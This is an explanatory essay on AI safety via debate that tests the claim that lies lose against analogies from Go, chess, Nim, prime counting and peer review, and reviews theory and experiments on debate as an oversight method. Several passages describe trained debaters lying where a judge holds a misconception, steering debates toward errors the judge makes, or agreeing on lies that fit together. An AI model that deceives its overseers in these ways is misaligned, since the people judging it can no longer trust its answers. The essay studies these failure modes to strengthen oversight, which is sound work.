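# Go, chess and scientific peer review as arguments that lies lose in AI debate

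## The claim about lying, and the comparisons offered for it

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue for their answers to a question before a judge who knows less than either of them, and training rewards the system the judge picks as the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that aim to let a weaker supervisor give a stronger system accurate feedback.

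AI debate works only if arguing for a false answer is a losing strategy. Nobody has proved this for arguments in ordinary language, and much of the claim's appeal comes from comparisons with settings where something similar seems to happen. For example, a novice can tell who won a game of Go between masters, and scientists catch each other's mistakes. These comparisons support the claim only to the extent that AI debate shares the features that make each setting work.

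### The debate game

People can train a system by showing it how to do a task. If they cannot do the task, they can still rate the system's attempts, as someone who cannot do a backflip can recognise a good one. Neither method works when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the person to see. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism.

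In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled how this regress became a game. He had imagined training one module to explain a system's answers and another to explain the explanations, which seemed to him like endless "epicycles". Then DeepMind's program AlphaGo showed how strong a system could become through competition and search. Irving realised that if one module looked for flaws and the next looked for flaws in those flaws, the two would be opponents. Go was therefore one of the sources of the idea, as well as a later illustration of it.

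In the debate game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater can only improve its chance of winning by reducing the other's. The game doesn't reward honesty directly, because nobody has a definition of honesty that a training program could apply. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but worried that the two would then settle on lies that fit together.

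The running example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so at this point the judge would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

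The debate never covers much of what the judge might want to know, such as Bali's beaches or how warm Alaska gets in summer. If the judge can reliably say which of two destinations is better, even the two opening answers save many comparisons. With 100 possible destinations, a judge working alone would need 99 comparisons to find the best one. In the debate the judge makes only one. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so her only safe opening is the best one.

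The same reasoning extends to longer debates. All the relevant points and counterpoints form a tree, far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* why one path might be enough. Alice could have attacked Bali as too hot, and Bob could have replied that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Alice chose the passport attack instead. If she is good at predicting which attacks will succeed, the failure of that attack is evidence that the attack on the heat would have failed too.

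That inference holds only if Alice is capable. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people as a researcher at OpenAI, likewise said in an interview with Filan (2021) that a debate transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the opponent raised the criticisms that mattered.

If Alice suggests Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule makes sense because the debates are for training, and a debater that loses this way learns to open with Hawaii. After training, users can skip the argument and take a debater's first answer, so it matters a lot what kind of answer the game rewards.

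### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues base the usefulness of debate on their central claim that, for a debater, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They immediately add that whether this refutation asymmetry holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

The claim is about difficulty, which depends on the judge. Refuting a lie here means getting the judge to see that it is a lie, so a correct objection that fails to convince the judge does not count. One worry in the 2018 paper is that Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, and it is unclear whether anything Bob could say would change the judge's mind.

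The paper states three further hopes for debate if the asymmetry holds. The first is that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, will reach such an equilibrium or come close. The third is that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. Each of these hopes could fail even if the asymmetry holds.

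"AI safety via debate" (2018) reported only small-scale evidence. In one experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to a weak image classifier that acted as judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of images, and to win it had to beat all nine possible false labels. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest side's share fell to 74.4%. That drop fits the idea that lying is hard largely because the liar is held to a definite story. However, neither program could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using ordinary language can lie about almost anything.

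Later writers have mostly avoided endorsing the claim. Irving and Askell restate it as a hypothesis about optimal play and don't mention which task is harder. According to the show notes to an 80,000 Hours interview with Christiano, if a debater fends off every attack, other attacks would probably have failed too. The notes also raise the question of whether that makes the debater's ideas right, and say that nobody knows whether complete honesty is the best strategy. A sketch of a safety argument from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes, among its premises, one that the system has become good at the debate game and another that being good at it implies being mostly honest. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say that theory does not settle whether debate helps weaker judges in practice.

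Language models can now hold the debates that were out of reach in 2018, and whether debate helps seems to depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found gains for people and mixed results for weaker models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether debate gives a weak judge better training labels.

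### Who offers which comparison

The 2018 paper relies on Go more than on any other comparison, and uses it in several ways. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, proposes a move, only a player of similar strength can tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer the move, the first can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, where even a novice can see which side has the higher score. Similarly, two players can settle whether a position is a win for the first player by playing it out. The paper also suggests that an amateur who watches one game between two professionals can estimate which of them is better, since the winner probably is. This third claim is about the players and is weaker than the other two. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), shows the tree of possible debates beside the tree of possible Go moves.

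Chess has a much smaller part in the 2018 paper. It appears mainly in lists of games that programs have mastered through self-play, as evidence that the training method can produce strong players. The paper's argument does not depend on a novice judging a game of chess.

"AI safety via debate" calls legal argument a useful analogy, since experts in court explain technical matters to judges and juries who know nothing of the field. OpenAI likewise compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. The paper also lists ways AI debate differs from human argument. A debater may choose which answer to defend, so the rules don't force anyone to argue for a falsehood. Exposing one flaw in the opponent's case is also enough, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for each argument they leave unanswered. The paper suggests studying when legal argument reaches the truth and when it doesn't.

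The comparison with science is less closely tied to the original writing on debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei do not argue from peer review, and neither does Irving in his 2019 interview. Irving and Askell mention it twice, first as something that might make people better judges, alongside practice and formal training, and then as a way for several judges to check each other's reasoning. Both mentions are about improving the judge, and Irving and Askell draw no inference from them about whether lies lose.

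Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, comes closer in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He defends the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and says it underlies debate "to some extent". Any sport worth watching, he argues, must let the audience see who is winning, even though playing it well is hard. Chess spectators can look at the remaining pieces and the position, though he grants that judging a position well can be difficult. His research example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike also says that academic research in general is easier to evaluate than to produce.

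If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees choosing at random would still agree on 62.5% of them, both accepting 6.25% and both rejecting 56.25%. The 77% agreement therefore shows some shared judgment, but less than it first seems to. It also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both can accept a paper whose error they both missed.

A larger gap separates Leike's principle from the refutation asymmetry. A good paper takes longer to write than to grade, but a deliberately misleading one could still be easier to write than to expose. Leike himself warns that inputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He also names cases where the principle fails, such as signatures, since it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature.

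Students read in a CeSIA course text that debating models "will expose each other's errors", because a debater who wants to win has an incentive to point out the other's flaws. People often say that scientists expose each other's errors too, so teaching materials like this can make the step from debate to science feel natural. But the reason given applies to scientists only if they have a comparable incentive.

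### Two claims that run together

In the 2019 interview, the host, Lucas Perry, read Irving the central claim and then said the asymmetry should make it easier for people to see who is telling the truth. Irving answered "Yep." Perry's interpretation combines two claims, that a weak judge can tell who won and that false claims lose, and one can be true without the other.

In a contest where two people shout their answers and a sound meter picks the louder, even the weakest judge will always name the right winner, but the truth of the answers doesn't affect the result. The opposite failure is also possible. Barnes gave Filan the example of a listener hearing two physicists discuss a problem the listener doesn't understand at all. Each physicist says the other's argument has a flaw. One of them is right and may have explained the refutation perfectly well, but the listener can't tell which objection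 to pursue.

Go seems to support both claims at once, which is probably why the comparison is persuasive. But Go players don't assert anything, so the comparison needs some translation. If the question is whether Black can win from a given position, Black is in effect defending the answer "yes". That answer is false if White can force a win. A move that loses against the right reply then corresponds to a lie, and the reply corresponds to its refutation. The player's sincerity doesn't matter, since an honest blunder and a deliberate trap have the same effect on the position. Players do set traps, though. Irving and colleagues note that a player who is behind has reason to start a large fight, which makes the expected score worse but raises the chance of winning, and they worry that a losing debater might turn to lying for the same reason.

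Translated into Go, "false claims lose" is true by definition if both sides play optimally, meaning that no player, however strong, could improve on their moves. "White can force a win" means that White has a winning answer to everything Black might try, however hard those answers are to find. If Black plays a move that fails against only one of 200 possible replies, and White overlooks that reply and loses, the novice will count the score correctly and name the right winner, but the false answer will have won the debate. The scoring rule therefore cannot establish the refutation asymmetry, which is a claim about difficulty.

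Asking the novice about individual moves doesn't help much either. Leike thinks that spectators can tell who is making impressive plays. Irving and colleagues are less hopeful about Go. They say an amateur can easily see who won but will struggle to say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game in view. If they are right, the novice can judge only the final result.

### What a comparison has to share

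An argument from analogy works only if the two cases share the features that produce the result. If the novice's verdict in Go is reliable because of the final count, then Go doesn't support a debate that has no equivalent of the count, however much that debate resembles a game in other ways. A commenter on the forum thread *ai safety via debate* raised a version of this point by asking whether a company could have two potential suppliers debate each other under these rules to decide which one to buy from. If so, the commenter asked, why has nobody done it, and if not, what difference between people and AI systems makes the idea work only for AI?

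The same test applies to discouraging comparisons. Barnes said that the example of political debate once made the proposal look unpromising to her, but that she later gave it less weight. In her view, people have hardly tried to design debates that favour the truth, and AI systems allow things that human debaters don't. For instance, an experimenter can save a copy of an AI debater from early in the argument and question that copy, which can't fit its answers to what the debater argues later.

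Five questions pick out the features that matter.

1. *Does an external check decide the end?* An external check is a rule or fact that settles a point without anyone having to trust either side, such as the score in Go or a verified quotation. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. In Irving's own example, a debater who misdefines a technical term loses as soon as the opponent points to the definition in Wikipedia.

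2. *Can the judge verify each step?* A judge who has never heard of a "free functor" may still be able to check that a conclusion about one follows from premises that both debaters accept. The 2018 paper makes this suggestion and immediately adds that it will probably leave readers uneasy. Verifying that a step is allowed is also a lesser thing than verifying that it is good, as the novice at the Go board shows.

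3. *Does winning mean being right?* If the question is who wins from a given Go position under optimal play, a result between perfect players is the answer. In a debate, winning means that the judge thought one side had said the more useful true thing, and a judge can be wrong about that.

4. *Is an equally strong opponent rewarded for refuting?* If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he cannot refute. Training both debaters as copies of one system deals with the mismatch, and the zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to attack. A critic of equal ability with nothing to gain might let the error pass.

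5. *Can the refutation be found and stated in the space allowed?* Irving gave the Future of Life Institute the case of a debater who claims that there are no black swans, when exactly one exists somewhere in the world. The refutation is a few words long and any judge would understand it, but the other debater has to find the swan. Other lies are easy to spot and slow to take apart, and a debate with a fixed number of short statements may end before the refutation is complete.

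## How a novice can judge a finished game of Go

Go does well on the first two of those questions. The rules determine when the game ends, and anyone who has learned them can check that each move was legal. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and when they stop, the side that holds more of the board wins. White gets extra points, called komi, often 6.5, because Black moves first. A novice who can count can compare the totals without judging how well either side played.

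The novice needs the count because weaker players can't understand the moves of a program like AlphaZero. But it isn't obvious why the final score of one game should be evidence about the first move. The connection is easier to see in a game small enough to write out in full.

### One path through a small tree

In a version of Nim, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and Alice goes first. Whoever takes the last stone wins. The question for debate is whether Alice can force a win.

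Only five games are possible, listed here by the number of stones taken on each turn: 1-1-1-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-1, 2-1-1 and 2-2. Alice takes the last stone in three of them and Bob in two. We can't answer the question from this tally, because the players choose which game happens.

We can answer this by working backwards from the end. A player facing one or two stones takes them all and wins. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. Alice faces four, so she can force a win by taking one stone and leaving Bob with three. She must start this way, because if she takes two, Bob takes the other two and wins.

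Suppose a novice who hasn't done this reasoning watches a single game between two optimal players, and it goes 1-2-1. An optimal player who can force a win never gives it up, and a player who can't force one has no move that changes this. The player who can force a win is therefore the same throughout the game. Once the table is empty, the novice can see who won, and so knows who could force a win from the full pile.

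The result of a game reliably shows which player the starting pile favored only if both players play optimally. In the game 1-1-1-1, Alice starts correctly but later takes one of the last two stones instead of both, and Bob wins. A novice would correctly name Bob as the winner but wrongly conclude that the starting pile favored him.

With larger piles, a single game saves a lot of work. Thirty stones allow 1,346,269 different games. Bob can force a win by always taking the number of stones that brings the total for Alice's move and his reply to three. Someone who trusted neither player would have to check this strategy against every choice Alice could make, a total of 1,024 games, but if both play optimally, one game of 20 moves is enough.

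### "There exists" and "for all"

Alice's win from four stones can also be written as a formula. There exists (∃) a number x such that, for all (∀) numbers y, there exists (∃) a number z with x + y + z = 4, where each number is 1 or 2. Taking x = 1 works, since z can be 2 when y is 1, and 1 when y is 2. Each ∃ is one of Alice's turns, when she needs only one good option, and each ∀ is one of Bob's, when she needs an answer to everything he might do.

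Irving and colleagues apply the same formula to debates:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements, and H is the judge, who reads them all and outputs yes or no. For this part of the argument, the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without any statements, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. One statement from Alice extends this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Bob's reply extends it to problems one level above NP, and each further turn adds another level. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debates reach PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

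The full theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the correct answer. The proof is two lines long because a textbook result already lets every such problem be written in the form of the formula above. The underlying idea is much older than AI debate. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace it to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on "alternating" computing machines.

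A short debate can settle a very long computation. For example, a program with 20 bits of memory has just over a million possible memory states, so it either finishes within about a million steps or loops forever. Alice states the result and the contents of the memory halfway through the run. If the result is false, at least one half of her account contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the contents at the midpoint of that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out to see who is right.

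This only works if the program does the same thing every time. If the process involves chance, Alice can pick the chance events that suit her. If she claims that 100 coin tosses all came up heads, a judge checking any one toss would find nothing wrong, although 100 heads in a row practically never happens. Irving and colleagues left open how a debate should handle such processes.

They also call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and don't expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, add that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. They also doubt that the theorem describes the right kind of advantage, because its debaters are better than the judge at computing, whereas a real AI system's advantage over people is more likely to come from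 facts it has learned.

### Counting primes by debate

The worked example in the 2018 paper is prime counting, shown here with small numbers. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't want to test all of them. So Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

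| Range in dispute | Primes Alice claims | Actual primes | How Alice splits her claim | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | none at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge now checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice had to put her extra prime somewhere because her numbers had to add up. If she had said six at the start, every count she gave for a half could have been true, and Bob would have had nothing to attack.

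The judge's work grows very slowly. 20 splits are enough for the numbers below about a million. Bob's job is harder, since he has to know which half is false on each turn. If he had picked 0–7 in the first round, he would have been attacking a true claim, and Alice would have won with a false total. The theorem assumes he never makes this mistake.

### A judge with a narrow window

A debate could be too long for a judge to remember even if every step is easy. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can follow only three consecutive ones. In theory, this limit doesn't make the judge any worse. Similarly, a Go novice can check each move against the position just before it, forget that move, and look at the score when the game is over.

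Each position contains everything that matters for what comes next, so the judge doesn't need to remember how the dispute got there. In the prime debate, the judge can check "two primes in 12–15" against the split that follows without seeing the earlier moves. The judge does need enough working memory to hold the statements themselves. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) covers judges with less memory than that. If the judge has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin flips, debates in which both sides see everything can settle only problems in P.

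In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little a judge has to read. In their method, cross-examination, Alice writes out a whole computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. Bob then points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the value of that gate and its two inputs. In a circuit of 1,024 gates, the pointer takes 10 bits, so the judge reads 13 bits.

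In general, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class slightly extends PSPACE by also giving the judge fixed extra information for each question length. A judge who reads k bits could look at no more than about 2ᵏ different places, so if every bit of an n-bit question matters, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

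They give the example of a question a million bits long, for which they say the judge would read about 20 bits however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a question of that length, and by their own formula a computation with a trillion gates would require the judge to read 43 bits, which is still very few. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who reads each bit correctly. The open problems they list include what happens when the debaters have limits, when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't exploit, and when the debate has to consult human values.

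A narrow window also works less well in language than in Go. A statement in an argument often depends on what somebody meant ten statements earlier, and the judge may have nothing like a board position that sums up the argument so far. Irving and colleagues expect that people restricted to windows may be weaker judges or make more errors.

### Complications inside the games

Even in Go, counting the score isn't always simple. Players usually stop before the board is full, once neither sees anything left to gain. By then some stones on the board are "dead", meaning their owner couldn't save them from capture. The players agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but a novice may not be able to tell which ones they are.

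Mistaking dead stones for live ones can change the score a lot. Suppose Black surrounds an area of 12 points with four dead White stones inside it. Under Chinese rules, where a side scores its stones plus the empty points it surrounds, Black gets 12 points for the area. A novice who thinks the White stones are alive might give White four points and count the eight empty points between the two colours as neutral. The margin would then be off by 16 points, far more than komi.

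The remedy is to keep playing until Black has captured the stones. Under Chinese rules this doesn't lower Black's score. Under Japanese rules a side scores surrounded points and captures but not its own stones, so each extra stone Black plays inside the area it has surrounded can lower its score by a point. The players therefore have to settle the status of the stones another way. The two systems nearly always produce the same winner, but their scores can differ by a point, which is enough to change the result of a very close game. Some rule sets also forbid recreating any earlier board position, which a judge who remembers only the last three positions can't enforce.

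Professional Go games rarely last more than 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite artificial ones of more than 10⁴⁷ moves, and their theorem covers Go only with a limit on turns. When the limit is too short to finish a game, they suggest that a debater should be able to win by admitting ignorance. For example, Alice says that 100 moves won't settle the game, and the two then play, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, he has shown that she was wrong.

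Chess has no score to count. A novice can verify checkmate without relying on the players' judgment, but strong players usually resign before it happens, and many games end in draws, some by agreement. A novice can see who won from a resignation, but it reflects the loser's own assessment of the position. Similarly, a draw between perfect players shows that White can't force a win, but a draw agreed by two tired players in an unclear position leaves that question open. As in Go, a novice who doubts the result could ask the players to continue, and the rules guarantee that the game would reach a definite result.

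### When the last step is a belief

A debate in ordinary language has no such guarantee. A rule can score the final position in Go, but the outcome of a debate depends on what the judge believes after hearing the final statement. H in the formula therefore now stands for a person's opinion. The reasoning about optimal play still holds, but its conclusion is about what the judge would believe.

Counting primes shows how much a single mistake by the judge can matter. Many people, asked quickly, would say that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Suppose a judge believes 91 is prime but is right about every other number below 128. There are 31 primes in that range. If Alice says there are 32, she can place the extra prime in whichever half contains 91 at each split. After seven splits the debate reaches 91, and the judge sides with her. If she says 31, Bob can steer the debate to 91 and beat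 her. The false answer wins, even though both debaters play perfectly and the judge is wrong about fewer than one number in a hundred, because the debate counts the numbers the judge believes are prime.

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* deals with this kind of failure. Even if people are wrong on only a small fraction of ordinary questions, trained debaters can steer towards unusual questions that people mostly get wrong. One proposed fix is to let Bob overwrite the judge's answers on a small fraction of questions, so that Alice wins only if her argument survives that many errors. But it is hard to decide which set of questions the fraction should be taken from, since the questions that come up in debates may look nothing like ordinary ones.

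The repair also rules out some arguments, including any exact count of primes, because one changed answer changes the total. Li and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their own protocol, where Bob wins if he can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Suppose a claim counts as true when most of 99 published papers support it. A few misjudged papers make no difference if Alice says that 66 support it, but a single one overturns her claim if she says 50. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theory on debate has treated human judgment as a black box that returns answers.

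Occasional wrong verdicts can do lasting damage in training too. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that must learn what the judge accepts from its verdicts alone, without seeing the correct answers. For any number d, they construct problems where the debaters can make at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. They prove this for cooperating debaters, so the extra mistakes aren't caused by an opponent's tricks.

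In a debate held in language, Bob can keep arguing, which the prime-counting rules didn't allow. If the judge thinks 91 is prime, Bob can correct that in a few seconds by saying "Multiply 7 by 13", so a wrong belief only does harm if no further argument can change it. Irving and colleagues worry that sometimes none can, because of belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They think that above some level of judging ability, the main limit would be the debaters' own ability, but they don't know whether people are above that level.

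In the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski objects that the PSPACE argument assumes a judge who has limited time but is otherwise perfect. He gives the example of a more realistic judge who approves any travel route that the AI system describes with a word like "peaceful", without checking the distance. Demski hopes that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad, and that the judge would accept it.

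This isn't enough if good arguments also have replies that the judge finds convincing, because the judge then sides with whoever spoke last. In the discussion under the essay, Rohin Shah argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski largely agreed, and hoped instead for a form of the refutation asymmetry in which convincing replies to true statements exist but are harder to find than replies to false ones.

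### What happens if the facts can be checked

The comparison might hold if the judge had something solid to check. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model roughly this situation mathematically. They treat a Go match as a debate in which each move is an argument for "my strategy is the better one". In Go, as with the solution to a set of equations, the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. They point out that a compelling lie may win a debate about restaurants or immigration policy.

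In their general model, only the debaters see the whole state of the world. The game is otherwise much like the 2018 one, and each possible answer is a measurable distance from the truth. A debate promotes truth if optimal play always leads to an answer at distance zero.

Most of their results concern a simple version called feature debate, which represents the world as a long list of features. Each argument reveals one feature. The judge can check any single feature, so a debater who lied about one would lose, and the model leaves such lies out. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly. Each debater gets N turns, and the one whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

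If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns to reveal, the honest debater wins, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more feature, the honest debater can lose. Suppose each debater has three turns, and the question is whether four particular features are all present, when each has a 1% chance of being present. If all four are present, the honest debater can reveal only three, and the judge still gives the fourth a 1% chance. The opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. Neither debater has lied, but the judge ends up 99% sure of the wrong answer.

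This failure occurs partly because the model's judge ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal. If the fourth feature were missing, the opponent could have won by showing that it was. A judge who considered why the opponent never did so would suspect that the feature was present.

Kovařík and Carey describe other ways short debates can fail. If the question is whether an odd number of features is present, each revealed feature can change the judge's view, and the judge can't know the answer until the last one. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, which forces the honest side to use a turn on the solution.

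It helps when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Their strengths then add up (on a logarithmic scale of odds), each side presents its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. The judge can still be far off. If ten reasons of strength 1 favour the truth and one reason of strength 3 opposes it, the judge is undecided after three turns each, but would be about 99.9% sure of the truth after seeing all the evidence. Short debates are more accurate when later features matter less and less. In a version where each feature counts half as much as the one before and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, the maximum error falls to an eighth of the answer's possible range after nine rounds and to a thirty-second after 25.

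If reversing the order of speaking changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate probably isn't a reliable guide to the truth. Checking this doesn't require knowing the right answer. But a debate can pass this test and still reach the wrong answer, since a judge who is wrongly sure that 91 is prime may be just as sure whoever speaks last.

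## What one win says about who is right

A novice can use one game to learn which side the starting position favoured. The amateur described by Irving and colleagues uses a game to guess which of two professionals is better. One result can't settle both questions, because a player can win through a good position or good play.

In the game of counting to 21, players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can force a win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. If both players are perfect, the first always wins, even though they are equally strong. A game between beginners depends mostly on who makes the last mistake.

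The winner of a debate may have had the true answer, or may simply have been the better debater.

### From one game to a rating

The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E(d) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Ignoring draws, this is the chance of winning. It is about 0.64 for a gap of 100 points, 0.76 for 200 and 0.91 for 400.

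Suppose the amateur knows that the two professionals are 200 points apart but not which one is stronger. The stronger player wins 76% of the time, so after one game the amateur can be 76% confident that the winner is the stronger player. The player who wins most of five games is the stronger one about 91% of the time, but the exact score matters. After a 3–2 result the amateur should still be only 76% confident, because two wins on each side cancel out, while after 5–0 the amateur can be 99.7% confident.

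These numbers depend on what the amateur knew beforehand. If the gap is only 50 points, one win justifies 57% confidence that the winner is the stronger player. If the gap is 200 points and the amateur was already 90% sure that the loser was stronger, one upset should lower that confidence only to 74%.

After a 5–0 result, the amateur still can't tell which moves were mistakes. This is a problem for one version of debate that Irving and colleagues consider, in which a different debater makes each statement and the judge scores each pair of opposing statements separately. The seventh debater on Alice's side would then have no reason to defend a lie told by the second. But the judge would have to rate individual statements, much as the amateur would have to rate individual moves. If the judge names only an overall winner, a debater who makes nine sound points and one false one gets the same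 reward for all ten.

### Skill and truth as separate advantages

In Go, being stronger means being more likely to win, so a win is direct evidence of strength. A debater's rating likewise measures how often judges side with that debater, but not whether the debater's answer is true. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting judges to favor true answers, which is that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments available.

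A simple model separates the debaters' skill from the advantage of defending the truth. Each debater has a skill rating, and whoever defends the truth gets b extra points. If the liar is s points more skilled than the honest debater, the honest debater wins with probability E(b − s), where E converts a rating difference into a probability of winning. The refutation asymmetry roughly corresponds to a positive b, but the honest debater wins more than half the time only if b is larger than s.

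| Liar's advantage in skill | Honest side wins if b = 100 | If b = 200 | If b = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| 100 | 50% | 64% | 85% |
| 200 | 36% | 50% | 76% |
| 400 | 15% | 24% | 50% |

Debates between copies of one system belong in the first row, where the judge's accuracy depends only on b. When the debaters differ in skill, a win is harder to interpret. Suppose b is 100, Alice is 200 points more skilled than Bob, and a coin toss decides which of them defends the truth. If Alice wins, there is only a 57% chance that she was right, because she would often have won with a falsehood too. If Bob wins, the chance is 70%. A judge who knows the skill difference should therefore trust a win by the weaker debater more.

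The proofs about optimal debate in effect make b infinite. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, for example, if Alice's original claim is correct and isn't too sensitive to errors in its parts, she can always win by breaking it down honestly and correctly, however skilled Bob is.

Li and colleagues' new protocol also makes honesty the best policy on each individual question, which is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average. Under an average guarantee, if honesty wins often enough across all questions, debaters trained to maximise their win rate will be honest on all but a small fraction of them. But suppose b is 200 on 90% of questions and −400 on the other 10%, perhaps because the judge holds a firm misconception there. The honest side wins 69% of debates overall, but the liar wins 91% of debates on that 10%, so a debater who can recognise those questions does best by lying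 on them.

### Measuring the advantage of truth

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured something very close to b. Their debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read, and a program marked which quotations appeared in the text. The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models with different methods for picking or improving arguments. Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The difference between the two ratings corresponds to that debater's b.

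The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When the best ones debated copies of themselves, a model judge chose the correct answer about 76% of the time, which corresponds to a b of 200 points.

Those 200 points may depend on the models and the debate format, so they shouldn't be treated as a general fact about truth. Khan and colleagues note that developers had already trained these models towards honesty, and that some debaters conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. They also expect that without verified quotations a liar could invent a different story. When one of the same models argued unopposed as an adviser, a condition called consultancy, selecting for persuasive arguments helped incorrect advisers more than correct ones.

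The ratings also depend on the judge. Khan and colleagues found that different judges gave the same debaters different ratings, and that stronger judges' ratings covered a wider range. Debaters' ratings rose when they were allowed to write longer arguments, so the researchers imposed a strict word limit to keep the ratings from partly measuring length.

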